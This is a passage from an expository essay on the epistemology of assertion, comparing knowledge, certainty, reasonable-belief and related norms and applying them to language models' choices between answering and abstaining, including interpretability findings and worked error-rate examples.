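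This shows that the knowledge norm can't fully account for what speakers should say, but it is less clear that the norm is false. Smith can't tell Tuesday from Monday, so any advice he could follow would be the same on both days. The directions he gave on Tuesday were still bad, and if he learned of the burst main he would want to run after the stranger and correct them. We can therefore use one standard to guide Smith's decision and another to assess what he said.

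Turri, in *Objections and Replies*, defends the excuse reply with experiments. In one, participants read about Brenda, who enters a baking contest that permits only natural sugar as a sweetener. She unknowingly uses artificial sweetener that a factory has put in a packet labelled "natural sugar". Nearly everyone said that nobody should criticise Brenda, but about half also denied that she had broken the rules, even though she had. When the question was whether she had "unintentionally" broken the rules, everyone agreed that she had. In another story, Robert tells his dinner guests that he owns an 1804 silver dollar, unaware that a dealer has sold him an altered 1904 coin. About half the participants denied that he had made a false statement. Turri thinks that people misdescribe such cases because they don't want to seem to blame an innocent person, and that philosophers who see nothing wrong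 with unlucky assertions do the same.

The results weaken the argument from "nobody would blame her" to "she broke no rule", but they don't establish that Robert broke a rule of assertion. The contest had a written rule about sugar, while the dispute here is over whether assertion has a rule requiring truth.

A more conciliatory option is to treat knowledge as a condition for an assertion's success, not for permission to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a proposal of this kind to Mehta. On this view, the cat owner was permitted to make her assertion even though it failed, just as a well-aimed shot can miss. This avoids talk of excuses but gives up the claim that speakers *must* know what they assert.

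### A rule that a deployed system can follow

A deployed system can act only on its confidence signal, so it has to follow a secondary norm, such as "answer when the confidence signal is high". Gerken's objection applies here too, since a program can follow this rule without thinking about its own knowledge. Williamson's appeal to dispositions suits such a system better, because engineers can test how it tends to behave.

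Suppose that a model receives 1,000 questions and knows the answers to 700. Its confidence signal is high for 95% of the questions that it knows and for 20% of those that it doesn't know. The results are as follows:

| | Signal high: answers | Signal low: abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Knows (700) | 665 | 35 |
| Does not know (300) | 60 | 240 |

The model answers 725 questions, and 60 of its answers (about one in twelve) break the knowledge norm, although all 60 comply with the secondary norm. A few of the 60 may be true by luck, and the truth norm would permit those. The model also withholds 35 answers that it knows. These abstentions don't break the knowledge norm, but they fail the standard of helpfulness that Schechter's examples illustrate.

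A perfect signal would be high for all 700 known questions and none of the others. The anti-luminosity argument gives one reason not to expect this. A model's reliability may decline gradually from famous painters to obscure ones, and a signal of limited precision will misjudge some questions near the boundary of what the model knows. The argument doesn't show that the error rate must be as high as 20%. A model that confuses two painters with the same name can have a high signal when it is nowhere near knowing the birthday, and better engineering might catch some of these mistakes. Raising the confidence threshold would also reduce the 60, but it would usually increase the 35.

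The cat owner had no idea that anything was wrong, but a developer that has measured the 20% knows in advance that about 60 answers in every 1,000 questions will break the norm, though not which ones. Brenda would be in a similar position if she had tested her packets of sugar and found artificial sweetener in one out of twelve. She could still say that she didn't know what was in the packet she opened, but that would be a much poorer excuse. A developer wouldn't improve its position by declining to measure, because an excuse has to show that the violation wasn't one's own fault, and skipping an easy test is a fault.

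Schechter separates excuses from justifications and exemptions. A person who breaks her promise to meet a friend because she must drive someone else to hospital has a justification, since her reason was good enough. Young children are exempt from some rules because they lack the capacities the rules presuppose. If a language model lacks the capacities needed for responsibility, it is also exempt, and it makes little sense to ask whether it has an excuse. Legal responsibility aside, the developer's best defence is the justification that the 665 good answers are worth the 60 bad ones. That defence depends on how much harm the bad answers do, whether a better signal was available at reasonable cost, and whether users had fair warning of the error rate.

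### Inside the choice between answering and abstaining

Interpretability researchers have begun to trace the computations that lead a model to answer or abstain. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude has a circuit, a group of connected internal features, that leads it by default to say that it can't answer, and that familiar names suppress this circuit. But a model might recognise a painter's name without having learned her birthday. If the name suppresses the circuit anyway, the model may invent a date.

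In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it answer questions it has no adequate basis for answering. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The first contains questions with no definitive answer, the second pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third includes questions that need several steps of reasoning, some with a necessary document removed.

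A language model writes by giving every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a score. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin a substantive answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". They call the result the commit-abstain margin:

Δ = (best score for answering) − (best score for abstaining)

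A margin of zero or more predicts that the model will answer. This prediction matched what the models then wrote 97.6% of the time. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But 27% of unanswerable questions also had a margin of zero or more, with rates ranging from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma model.

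To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each part of the model without changing the model itself. They set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them all. Gates on parts that mattered to the decision resisted the pressure, while gates on irrelevant parts did not. The parts whose gates resisted made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining were mostly in later ones. Usually, a tendency to answer built up first, and a late correction was often too weak to reverse it.

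When the researchers amplified the abstaining parts by a factor of up to three, the rate of wrongful answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the rate of wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering parts had the opposite effect. Extreme amplification of the answering parts nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but many wrongful answers remained even when the researchers amplified the abstaining parts a thousandfold.

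However, removing the answering parts mostly turned abstentions into answers. If the two groups of parts simply had opposite effects, the models would have abstained more. The removal also made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the answering parts evidently help the models tell the two apart.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate network to read these parts and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the model's own margin, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The method also beat the models' own margins on two question sets not used in training, and on two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The improvement on both measures means that the original models were not using some of the information they contained.

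The cat owner had an excuse because she had no sign that her cat was gone. Some of these models, however, produced an answer despite internal signs that the question was unanswerable, so they were more like a speaker who makes an assertion despite good reason to doubt it. If a developer could easily use those signs and chose not to, it would be harder to excuse the resulting errors as bad luck.

The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones, such as when the painter's birthday is. A model that has confused her with someone else may contain no sign of the mistake for a second network to detect.

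## Stronger norms: certainty and knowing that one knows

A norm stricter than knowledge is one way to guard against speakers who wrongly think they know something. It would forbid claims that only just qualify as known, leaving some room for misjudgment. But the philosophers who propose stricter norms mostly defend them with evidence from conversation, the same kind of evidence that supports the knowledge norm.

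### The certainty norm

"Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds about as bad as Moore's version, which has "I don't know" instead. Listeners also ask "Are you sure?" as readily as they ask "How do you know?" Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, takes this as evidence that people may assert only what they are certain of. On his account, someone for whom a claim is certain is at least in a position to know it, so the certainty norm can also explain the evidence about "know".

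The knowledge norm could explain the new evidence if knowledge required certainty. Unger believed that it does, and concluded that nobody knows anything, because nobody is ever completely certain. Stanley replies that people can know things without being certain of them. "Everything anyone knows is true" is a truism, but "I'm certain of everything I know" is not. Adding "In fact, it is" to "I know the shop is open" is redundant, but adding "In fact, I'm certain of it" tells the listener something new. We can also say of a cautious man that he knows who won an election but is only fairly certain of it. This sounds odd only when he says it about himself, because he is then asserting something while admitting that he isn't certain of it. Stanley concludes that the problem is with his assertion, not his claim to knowledge.

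"Certain" can describe a person or a proposition. A person has subjective certainty when she has the highest degree of confidence in something. A proposition has epistemic certainty for her when her evidence gives it the highest degree of justification. Stanley states a norm for each but treats the epistemic one as basic, since a rational speaker who tried to follow it would assert only what she felt certain of. *Certainty and Assertion* (Vollet 2020) also argues that the epistemic norm is basic. A norm of subjective certainty would permit a man to assert that he is a cabbage if his favourite guru's book had completely convinced him of it. It would also let a doubtful speaker gain permission to assert something just by becoming more convinced of it. Similarly, a chatbot that printed "100% confident" beside a wrong birthday would still lack epistemic certainty.

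Stanley also argues from testimony. A listener who takes a speaker's word for something seems to have slightly weaker grounds for it than the speaker had, yet listeners can gain knowledge this way. If the speaker's grounds were only just enough for knowledge, the listener's would fall short, so a speaker who wants to pass on knowledge needs stronger grounds than knowledge requires. Turri's idea that assertion exists to pass on knowledge would then support a stricter norm than his own. But the argument may prove too much. If each retelling weakens the grounds, a speaker needs much stronger grounds when a claim will pass through five people than when it will stop with the listener, and no single level of certainty would be enough for every chain of retellings.

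In *Certainty in Action*, Beddor (2020) extends the view from speech to action, arguing that epistemic certainty is the standard for relying on a premise when deciding what to do.

Experiments favour the knowledge norm. In one by Turri, participants read about Angelo, who is in a cabin during deer season when he hears two loud bangs from the forest. His daughter asks whether somebody is hunting nearby. One group judged whether Angelo should say so and whether he knew it, and the vast majority either accepted both or denied both. Another group judged whether he should say so and whether he was certain, and only half gave matching answers. In a second experiment, participants who learned that a speaker knew something agreed that she should assert it, while those who learned only that she was certain of it disagreed, although the claim was true in both versions. The second result counts mainly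 against a norm of subjective certainty, since calling a speaker certain describes how sure she feels, and Vollet can agree that feeling sure isn't enough for assertion.

### Do these norms forbid ordinary talk?

Stanley accepts that a certainty norm would be impossibly demanding if certainty meant being willing to bet on a claim at any odds, since almost nobody could then properly say that the shop is open. He argues that the standard for counting as "certain", like the standard for counting as "tall", depends on the conversation. On this view, a speaker may say that the shop is open as long as they could also say, in that conversation, that they are certain it is.

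Vollet supports this with a pair of cases. A passenger whose plane has just landed can tell a friend on the phone that it's certain he is on the ground, because he can see it through the window. A student in a class on Descartes can look at a table and deny that it's certain a table is there, since an evil demon might be deceiving her. Both can clearly see what they are talking about, but the class has adopted a higher standard for certainty.

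Speakers seem to be aware of such shifts. Suppose John says it is certain that Robert will arrive at ten, then admits that he can't rule out an exceptional traffic jam. He can explain that he didn't mean *that* certain, just as someone who had called Robert tall could explain that he didn't mean *that* tall. If John had said "I know", it would be puzzling for him to explain that he didn't mean that sort of knowledge. Vollet concludes that a standard that changes with context is more plausible for "certain" than for "know".

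Duncan Pritchard doubts that the standard ever falls low enough. He imagines Jenny, who gets off a train in an unfamiliar town, asks the first person she meets for directions and promptly sets off. He thinks she knows the way but that nobody would call her certain. If he is right, the certainty norm forbids her to direct the next traveller. Vollet answers that Jenny acts without hesitation, which suggests that she is certain enough for the occasion. If she instead has real doubts, it seems right that she should hedge, perhaps by saying "I was told it's this way".

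Pritchard also describes striding towards his car in a car park when his wife asks whether he is certain that it's there. He thinks he would be unlikely to say yes. Vollet finds "Yes, I'm pretty certain" a natural reply, and notes that it upholds the original claim that the car is there, whereas "No, but it's probably there" would retreat from it.

The appeal to context answers the objection, but it removes much of the difference between the certainty norm and the knowledge norm. Vollet suggests that in undemanding conversations, which he takes to be common, a claim counts as certain for a person whenever she has good enough grounds to know it. In those conversations the two norms permit the same assertions, and the certainty norm is stricter only when something raises the standard for certainty.

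Those are also the cases where Vollet's norm has an advantage. A friend's word is usually enough for repeating a story at dinner, but a court expects a witness to have first-hand knowledge. To explain this, a defender of the knowledge norm has to say either that the standard for "know" changes between the dinner table and the court, as DeRose does, or that the extra demand comes from somewhere other than the norm of assertion. Greenberg takes the second approach in discussing Sally and the express train, where he traces the difference to what the listener stands to lose. So Vollet's norm explains the witness case neatly, but it isn't the only possible explanation.

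### "I don't know whether I know"

"Dogs bark, but I don't know whether I know that they do" also sounds wrong, and David Sosa argues in *Dubious assertions* that the knowledge norm can't properly explain why. Nobody can know Moore's original sentence, but somebody could know this one, because she could know that dogs bark without knowing that she knows it. The knowledge norm therefore permits her to assert it. The know-that-you-know norm forbids her to, because knowing that she knows the whole sentence would require knowing that she knows that dogs bark, which the second half of the sentence rules out.

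Benton, in *Dubious Objections from Iterated Conjunctions*, replies that Sosa's sentence is less bad than Moore's. Suppose you know that the Giants won the 1954 World Series, but a friend disagrees. You might stop being sure that you know it while remaining confident that they won. Benton thinks you could then say, a little clumsily, "The Giants won in '54, but I don't know whether I know that." You couldn't say, "The Giants won in '54, but I don't know that they did." When Sosa's sentence does sound wrong, Benton thinks it is because the speaker is careless in making a claim while admitting that she can't tell whether she is entitled to make it. She may satisfy the knowledge norm, but her assertion lacks secondary propriety. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2016), in *Doubting Assertion*, also concludes that Sosa's objection poses no real threat to the knowledge norm.

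Vollet rejects explanations of this kind. Carelessness should matter less when little depends on the claim, but he thinks such sentences sound bad even in idle conversation. He also thinks the explanation helps defenders of the truth norm. If speakers must know that they comply with whatever norm governs assertion, then a truth norm already requires them to know that what they say is true. "How do you know?" would be a fair question under either norm, so it would no longer be evidence for the knowledge norm.

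Benton can avoid this result by keeping the secondary requirement weak. In DeRose's version, speakers need only reasonably believe that they are complying with the norm. Someone who says she doesn't know whether she knows has usually suspended judgment about whether she knows, so she doesn't meet even this requirement. If the same requirement were added to the truth norm, speakers would need only a reasonable belief that their claims are true. People can have that belief while admitting that they don't know, so Moore's sentence would still be hard to explain with the truth norm.

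### The regress

One could also reach the know-that-you-know norm by combining the knowledge norm of assertion with another popular principle, which Hawthorne and Stanley defend, that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. Asserting is an action, and the speaker's reason for thinking it permissible is that she knows what she is about to say, so she must know that she knows it. Littlejohn, in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, treats this consequence as a reason to reject the principle about action, because he finds it more plausible that knowledge is enough for assertion.

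Requiring speakers to know that they comply with the norm starts a regress. If the norm requires a speaker to know that p (Kp), knowing that she complies requires her to know that she knows it (KKp). If KKp then becomes the norm, knowing that she complies requires KKKp, and so on. Some philosophers hold that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, which would make all the levels equivalent and the regress harmless, but Williamson, Hawthorne and DeRose disagree. If Williamson's anti-luminosity argument is sound, knowing that one knows isn't luminous either, so a speaker can satisfy KKp without satisfying KKKp.

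Vollet uses this regress against defenders of the knowledge norm and recommends stopping at the first level. But his own norm faces a similar difficulty. "Dogs bark, but it's not certain that it's certain that they do" sounds wrong too, although the certainty norm doesn't require certainty about certainty. He explains that mentioning the higher level raises the standard for that conversation. A defender of the knowledge norm could explain Stanley's original sentence in the same way, by saying that mentioning certainty raises the standard from knowledge to certainty.

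### Neta's norm

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ram Neta's norm requires a speaker to have a justified belief that she knows what she asserts. This is weaker than requiring her to know that she knows. The belief need not be true, so the norm isn't factive. In *Is Justification Knowledge?*, Madison defends a similar norm that requires the speaker to have justification for believing that she knows, whether or not she forms that belief.

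Madison's rule permits the cat owner's and the café customer's assertions, so neither speaker needs an excuse. It forbids Moore's sentence because a speaker who admits that she doesn't know gives up the claim to be justified in thinking that she does. Someone who asks "How do you know?" is asking for that justification. The rule also changes the verdict on Captain Aubrey's forecast about the French fleet. Madison thinks Aubrey's long experience justifies him in believing that he knows what the French will do, so Aubrey may state it flatly even if he turns out to be wrong.

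Madison defends this rule over a plain requirement of justified belief, on the grounds that a person can be justified in believing something while admitting that she doesn't know it. But a person can likewise be justified in believing that she knows something while admitting that she doesn't know whether she does. Madison's rule therefore seems to permit at least some assertions of Sosa's sentence, which a stricter norm was supposed to rule out.

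Neta's norm forbids Gerken's small child to say that there is an apple on the table if she is too young to believe that she knows it. Madison's might permit it, provided that people can have grounds for a thought they can't yet form.

Neither version is strict about errors. In the earlier example, a model gave 60 answers it didn't know. A high confidence signal might well count as justification for treating an answer as known, in which case Madison's rule would permit all 60.

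### What each further level costs

A simple model shows how much the know-that-you-know norm would forbid. Suppose the traveller who walks backwards from the departures board reads it correctly from up to 100 metres away but misreads it from any further. Suppose also that she knows her gate only if she would still read it correctly from 10 metres further back. She is equally likely to stop at any point within the 100 metres.

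Her reading is true wherever she stops. She knows her gate if she is within 90 metres of the board. She knows that she knows it only if she would still know it from 10 metres further back, so she must be within 80 metres.

In general, let m be the margin, which is 10 metres here. If true cases lie evenly at distances from 0 to 10m from the nearest error, a norm that requires k levels of knowledge demands a distance of km and permits (100 − 10k)% of them:

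| Norm | Distance needed from the nearest error | True assertions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | none | 100% |
| Knowledge | m | 90% |
| Know that you know | 2m | 80% |
| Three levels of knowledge | 3m | 70% |

At ten levels the permitted share falls to zero. Every assertion these norms forbid within the 100 metres is true, so adding levels would not help a traveller who could tell exactly where she stood to avoid false statements.

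The second level becomes useful when she has to estimate her position. Suppose her estimate can be wrong by up to 10 metres in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If she names the gate whenever she thinks she is within 90 metres, she will name it at an average of 90 of the 100 stopping points, and at 2.5 of those she will be too far away to know the answer. If she speaks only when she thinks she is within 80 metres, she will always know what she says. But she will give 80 known answers instead of 87.5, so she loses three known answers for every unknown one she avoids.

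Adding a third level would lose her another 10 answers without avoiding any more mistakes, because the second level already allows for the largest possible error in her estimate. A developer can therefore stop the regress once the safety margin covers the inaccuracy of the signal. The program only has to compare a number with a threshold, and doesn't have to know that it has complied.

The 10% loss per level depends on cases being spread evenly. Extra levels would lose very little if most travellers stood directly beneath the board, and far more if most stood near the 100-metre limit. The loss would also be larger for a model whose users mostly asked about obscure painters.

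### When caution is worth the lost answers

Nguyen and colleagues measured this trade-off in an experiment. On their figures, amplifying the parts of a model that promote abstaining would avoid 9.9 wrongful answers for every 100 unanswerable questions and lose 9.5 answers for every 100 answerable ones. The study did not check whether answers to the answerable questions were correct, so some of the lost answers might have been wrong.

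The trade-off becomes less favourable when most questions have answers. If the rates stayed the same and 900 out of 1,000 questions were answerable, the change would avoid about 10 wrongful answers and lose about 86 others. It would be worthwhile only if a wrongful answer did more than eight or nine times as much harm as a needless abstention, which is unlikely for questions about café opening hours.

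In drug dosing, by contrast, a nurse who gets no answer may lose a few minutes calling a pharmacist, while an answer that confuses milligrams with micrograms is wrong by a factor of a thousand and could kill the patient. Even a strict rule that withheld dozens of correct doses for each dangerous one it stopped could be justified, as long as the nurse could ask elsewhere.

Lackey gives a medical case in which knowledge seems insufficient for assertion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a patient's test results arrive on his oncologist's day off. Before she meets him, she has time only to hear from a colleague that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows the diagnosis but nothing else about the results. Lackey thinks the oncologist should not assert the diagnosis to him, because an expert speaking as an expert needs more than an isolated, second-hand fact. Benton disputes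 such cases. The fault may be professional rather than epistemic, since the patient will have questions that his doctor can't answer.

A developer can use the example without settling that dispute. An instruction to be certain before giving a dose is hard to enforce, because the model may simply state a higher confidence. If the model is instead required to check the dose against a second source, along with the units and the patient's weight, an examiner can test whether it did. The second source has to be independent, because two websites that copied the same misprint would agree and both be wrong.

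## Weaker norms: reasonable belief and assertion without belief

Under Lackey's reasonable-belief norm, a speaker needs good evidence, enough to make what she says reasonable to believe, but she does not have to believe it. A model that has checked a dose against an independent source has good evidence for it, so it can meet this norm even if nobody can say whether the model believes anything.

### Selfless assertion

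Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella has believed in creationism since she was a small child, as a matter of faith. But she recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, and she thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it.

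Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. Such assertions have three features:

1. The speaker doesn't believe the claim, for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as faith or grief.
2. She is aware that the available evidence supports the claim very well.
3. She asserts it because of that evidence.

Many philosophers agree that Stella says what she should. But if knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know what she tells her class, so the knowledge norm forbids her to say it. The usual appeal to bad luck doesn't work here because Stella's claim is true and her evidence is good, whereas the cat owner said something false.

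Lackey's full norm has two conditions. It must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and this must be at least part of why she asserts it. The second condition rules out an assertion by a teacher who has read all the evidence but chooses her answer by tossing a coin.

### Rational credibility and justified belief

Igor Douven's norm permits people to assert only what is rationally credible to them. Simion's *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility* sets out Douven's argument, which starts from the premise that people should do only what it is rational for them to do. It follows that they should assert only what it is rational for them to assert. Douven also holds that believing something is asserting it to oneself, so if it is rational to assert something, it is rational to believe it.

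Christoph Kelp objects to the last step with an example. Suppose someone offers you a million true beliefs if you assert that two plus two equals five. If rationality is about gaining true beliefs, it is rational to make the assertion, but you still have no reason to believe it. Simion adds that the argument leaves open what makes a belief rational. Douven has in mind the kind of justification that turns a true belief into knowledge when luck doesn't interfere. But Williamson thinks it is rational to believe only what one knows, so he could use the same argument to support the knowledge norm.

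Jonathan Kvanvig's justified-belief norm sets a similar standard. It requires the kind of justification that puts people in a position to know things, though the claim may be false or true only by luck. Unlike Lackey, Kvanvig thinks selfless assertions fail by purely epistemic standards, though he grants that they are appropriate all things considered.

### Is assertion as weak as belief?

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, still require speakers to believe what they assert, but argue that ordinary belief takes little confidence. In one of their examples, John is bringing takeaway to dinner, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that it will be Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. Liam can say, "I think he'll bring Indian," and they argue that he can equally well say, "He'll bring Indian." They also permit some assertions that are more likely to be false than true,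 if the speaker has no better answer to the question.

Their best argument concerns how people ask for assertions. Before an election with five serious candidates, Latif asks Marta, "What do you think will happen?" She replies, "Joe will win." This exchange is ordinary, although both realise that nobody knows who will win. If assertion required knowledge, asking people what they think would be a strange way to get them to assert things.

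Two observations suggest that Marta's reply isn't short for "I think Joe will win". If it were, she should be able to add "but I don't know", yet "Joe will win, but I don't know" sounds as bad as any of Moore's sentences. Mandelkern and Dorst also point out that "Joe will win" is a poor answer to "What does Mark think will happen?" If speakers could leave out "I think that", they should be able to leave out "Mark thinks that" too.

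This is good evidence that Marta's answer is about the election, not her state of mind. It is weaker evidence about what flat assertions require in general, because Latif has told her that an opinion is enough. Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that she is making a prediction, which has a lower standard. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that this explains nothing unless predictions can be identified without appealing to the norm. The wording of Latif's question seems to provide a way to do that. A friend who heard only "Joe will win", and not the question, might well take Marta to have inside information.

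### Do selfless speakers believe what they say?

In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri tested whether ordinary readers agree that these speakers lack belief. He used Lackey's stories about Stella and about Sebastian, a paediatrician. Sebastian recognises that all the evidence shows no link between vaccines and autism. But his daughter was diagnosed with autism soon after a vaccination, and grief has made him doubt what he used to believe. He realises that his doubt comes from grief, so when a patient's parents ask about a connection, he tells them there is none.

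The first three experiments left out Lackey's explicit statement that the speaker doesn't believe the claim. In the fourth, participants read that Sebastian didn't believe it. In most versions, participants judged whether the speaker believed or knew the claim "at least on some level".

| Story | Participants | Agreed that the speaker believes or knows it | Agreed that the speaker should say it |
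|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian | 99 | 89% | 84% |
| Sebastian, without "at least on some level" | 51 | 73% | 67% |
| Stella (some were asked whether she "recognises" it) | 150 | 81% | 87% |
| Sebastian, with belief explicitly denied | 50 | 80% believes, 74% knows | 76% |

Turri concludes that selfless speakers are ordinary speakers who know what they say. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, objects that Lackey stipulates that Stella doesn't believe in evolution, so participants who reject this are judging a different story. Gaszczyk (2019), in *A Critique of Turri's Experimental Research on Selfless Assertions*, adds that it is unclear what believing something "at least on some level" means. He suspects that without that phrase, only just over half of participants would attribute knowledge. But the second experiment dropped the phrase, and participants were still about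 as willing to say that Sebastian knew as that he believed.

The experiments weaken the intuition behind Lackey's argument, though they can't show that assertion without belief is impossible. If readers assume that Sebastian believes what he says, even after reading that he doesn't, they may not be approving of assertion without belief when they approve of his answer.

The participants may also have approved for moral reasons. In Stella's case, 82% thought it would be morally bad not to tell the children about evolution, and the worse they thought it, the more strongly they agreed that she should. Simion argues that Stella breaks the knowledge norm but is blameless, because her duty as a teacher overrides it. No one would object if Stella told her mother that she doesn't know how humans came into being, but to comply with the norm she would have to tell her class the same thing, and she might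 lose her job.

Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, answers with a case in which the speaker has no duty to speak. Jimmy has good evidence that Santa Claus doesn't exist, but he can't quite believe it, perhaps because he is afraid of getting no presents. His younger brother asks, and Jimmy says, "There is no Santa." This may be unkind, but it seems acceptable as an assertion.

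Another defence of the knowledge norm is that Stella speaks for her school, just as a copywriter speaks for a toothpaste company. Tebben replies with the example of Bruno, whose depression makes him believe that his life will bring only frustration and sorrow. Bruno considers his loving family and stable job and, speaking only for himself, honestly tells his wife that he has a happy future.

Tebben still defends the knowledge norm, because he thinks knowledge requires commitment rather than belief. People who are committed to a claim must reason and act as though it is true, whatever their psychology. His argument starts from the theory that beliefs don't exist. This theory could be true, and if it is, scientists might discover that. They would then know something without believing it, so knowledge can't require belief.

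On this account, Stella knows that humans evolved, because she has good evidence and commits herself to the claim by asserting it. But someone who thinks knowledge requires belief can resist the argument. They could say that if there were no beliefs, scientists might find evidence of this without anyone strictly knowing it.

### Moore's sentences without a knowledge norm

Defenders of weaker norms still have to explain what is wrong with "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". Lackey admits that her norm permits Sebastian to assert "Vaccines don't cause autism, but I don't know that they don't", because it is reasonable for him to believe both halves. She therefore adds a second norm, which forbids assertions that the speaker can reasonably expect to mislead people, given the purposes of the conversation.

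Willard-Kyle asks why the sentence would mislead anyone unless listeners expect speakers to have something like knowledge. He also thinks the extra norm is too demanding. Suppose a woman who studied philosophy mentions her education to men who tend to assume, from prejudice, that she went to secretarial school. As a speaker, she shouldn't have to correct their assumption every time.

Douven first suggested that Moore's sentences sound odd because we rarely hear them. He later conceded that this can't be the whole explanation, since we rarely hear "John seeks a unicorn" either, and it doesn't sound odd in the same way. His second explanation is that nobody can rationally believe such a sentence. It assumes that anyone who rationally believes p is at least as confident that she knows p as that she doesn't. If Cr stands for her degree of confidence and K for "I know that p", the argument runs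 as follows:

1. Suppose she rationally believes "p, and I don't know that p". Then she rationally believes p.
2. By the assumption, Cr(K) ≥ Cr(not K). These add up to 1, so Cr(not K) is at most ½.
3. Rationally believing the whole sentence requires more than ½ confidence in it, and therefore more than ½ in its second part. So Cr(not K) is greater than ½, which contradicts step 2.

Willard-Kyle rejects the assumption. In a community of sceptics who teach that almost nobody knows anything, a member could look out of the window and rationally believe that it is raining while being nearly sure that she doesn't know it.

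Simion argues that even if the proof worked, it wouldn't explain why Moore's sentences sound contradictory. Nobody can rationally believe that two plus two equals five, yet saying so sounds false rather than contradictory. If asserting something conveyed only that it was reasonable for the speaker to believe it, a nervous passenger could say, "Flying is the safest way to travel, but I don't believe it is," without sounding contradictory.

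Mandelkern and Dorst reply that the knowledge norm can't fully explain Moore's sentences either. A game-show contestant admits that he doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. The host tells him to guess, and he says, "The war started in 1760." That sounds fine, but "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" does not. The contestant doesn't know the date in either case, so his ignorance can't explain why only the second sounds wrong. They suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, even if they admit their doubts immediately before or after. This rule fits the examples, but they concede that they can't say why it would exist.

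### Being in a position to know

Willard-Kyle's own norm keeps the standard of knowledge but drops the requirement of belief. It permits people to assert only what they are in a position to know. A person is in a position to know something if someone with her evidence, in her circumstances, could know it, even if psychological obstacles prevent her from knowing it. For example, a hypochondriac whose tests are clear and whose doctor says he is healthy is in a position to know that he doesn't have the flu, even though he can't stop believing that he does. But someone who could easily look up the capital of Estonia isn't in a position to know it until she looks it up.

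The norm permits only true assertions, so it forbids the cat owner's. It also forbids the café customer's, because his evidence comes from a stopped clock. It permits Sebastian's. Willard-Kyle is less sure that it permits Stella's, because her other religious beliefs might prevent her evidence from giving her knowledge.

Moore's sentences are no longer a problem, since nobody can know one and so nobody is in a position to know one. Oddly, though, Sebastian may tell the parents that there is no connection and then tell his therapist that he doesn't know whether that is true, but he may not assert both together. Willard-Kyle compares him to an author who knows each claim in her book but isn't in a position to know that they are all true, because a long book probably contains a mistake.

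### When a model's documents contradict its training

Norms about evidence suit AI systems because such norms can apply to a speaker with no beliefs, and because an examiner can inspect documents more easily than a model's internal states. These norms matter most when the documents conflict with the model's internal states.

Suppose someone asks a model with a search tool for the landscape painter's birthday. Without documents, the model always answers 14 March, because of the page about her namesake. The search returns a museum catalogue and a biography, and both give 9 June. The model's internal representations still favour 14 March, but it answers, "She was born on 9 June."

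If those representations count as the model's beliefs, this closely resembles a selfless assertion. One difference is that Stella's disbelief comes from faith, while the model's comes from a text, which is evidence of a sort. If the model had learned 14 March from several good biographies, it would be less clear that 9 June was the reasonable answer. Here the training evidence is poor, so the norms give these verdicts on "She was born on 9 June":

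| Norm | If the documents are right | If they share a misprint |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, with belief required | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Knowledge, on Tebben's account | Permitted, if the model can make commitments | Forbidden |
| Position to know | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Reasonable belief (Lackey) and rational credibility (Douven) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Justified belief (Kvanvig) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
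| Weak belief (Mandelkern and Dorst) | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The norms that require belief awkwardly imply that the model should withhold the better-supported date. This changes if "the model knows" means only that it reliably gives a correct answer. Given the documents, the model reliably answers 9 June, so in this sense it knows the date if the documents are right.

The model could instead write, "The museum's catalogue gives 9 June." All of these norms permit this if the model has read the catalogue correctly, but the user then has to decide whether to trust the catalogue. Lackey's rule against misleading people might also require the model to mention the conflict if its memory is often right when documents are wrong.

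Developers can also test Lackey's second condition, that the evidence must be part of the reason for the assertion. They can change the date in both documents and ask again. If the model still answers 9 June, the documents were probably not the reason for its answer. The position-to-know norm, as stated, doesn't require this. It would permit a model with good documents to ignore them and answer from memory, as long as they supported its answer.

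The main drawback of Lackey's and Douven's norms is that they permit well-supported falsehoods. Suppose a museum's chatbot answers 1,000 questions by copying dates faithfully from a respected catalogue, and 30 of the dates are wrong. All 1,000 answers could be permissible under these norms, and the developer could defend them by describing the process. At least the 30 wrong answers would violate the position-to-know norm, however good the process was.

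These norms don't excuse every process. If curators report that the catalogue is unreliable about birthdays, relying on it for birthdays is no longer reasonable. But someone has to discover the problem by comparing the dates with other records, and a norm that applies to each answer given the evidence already available doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

### Matching force to evidence

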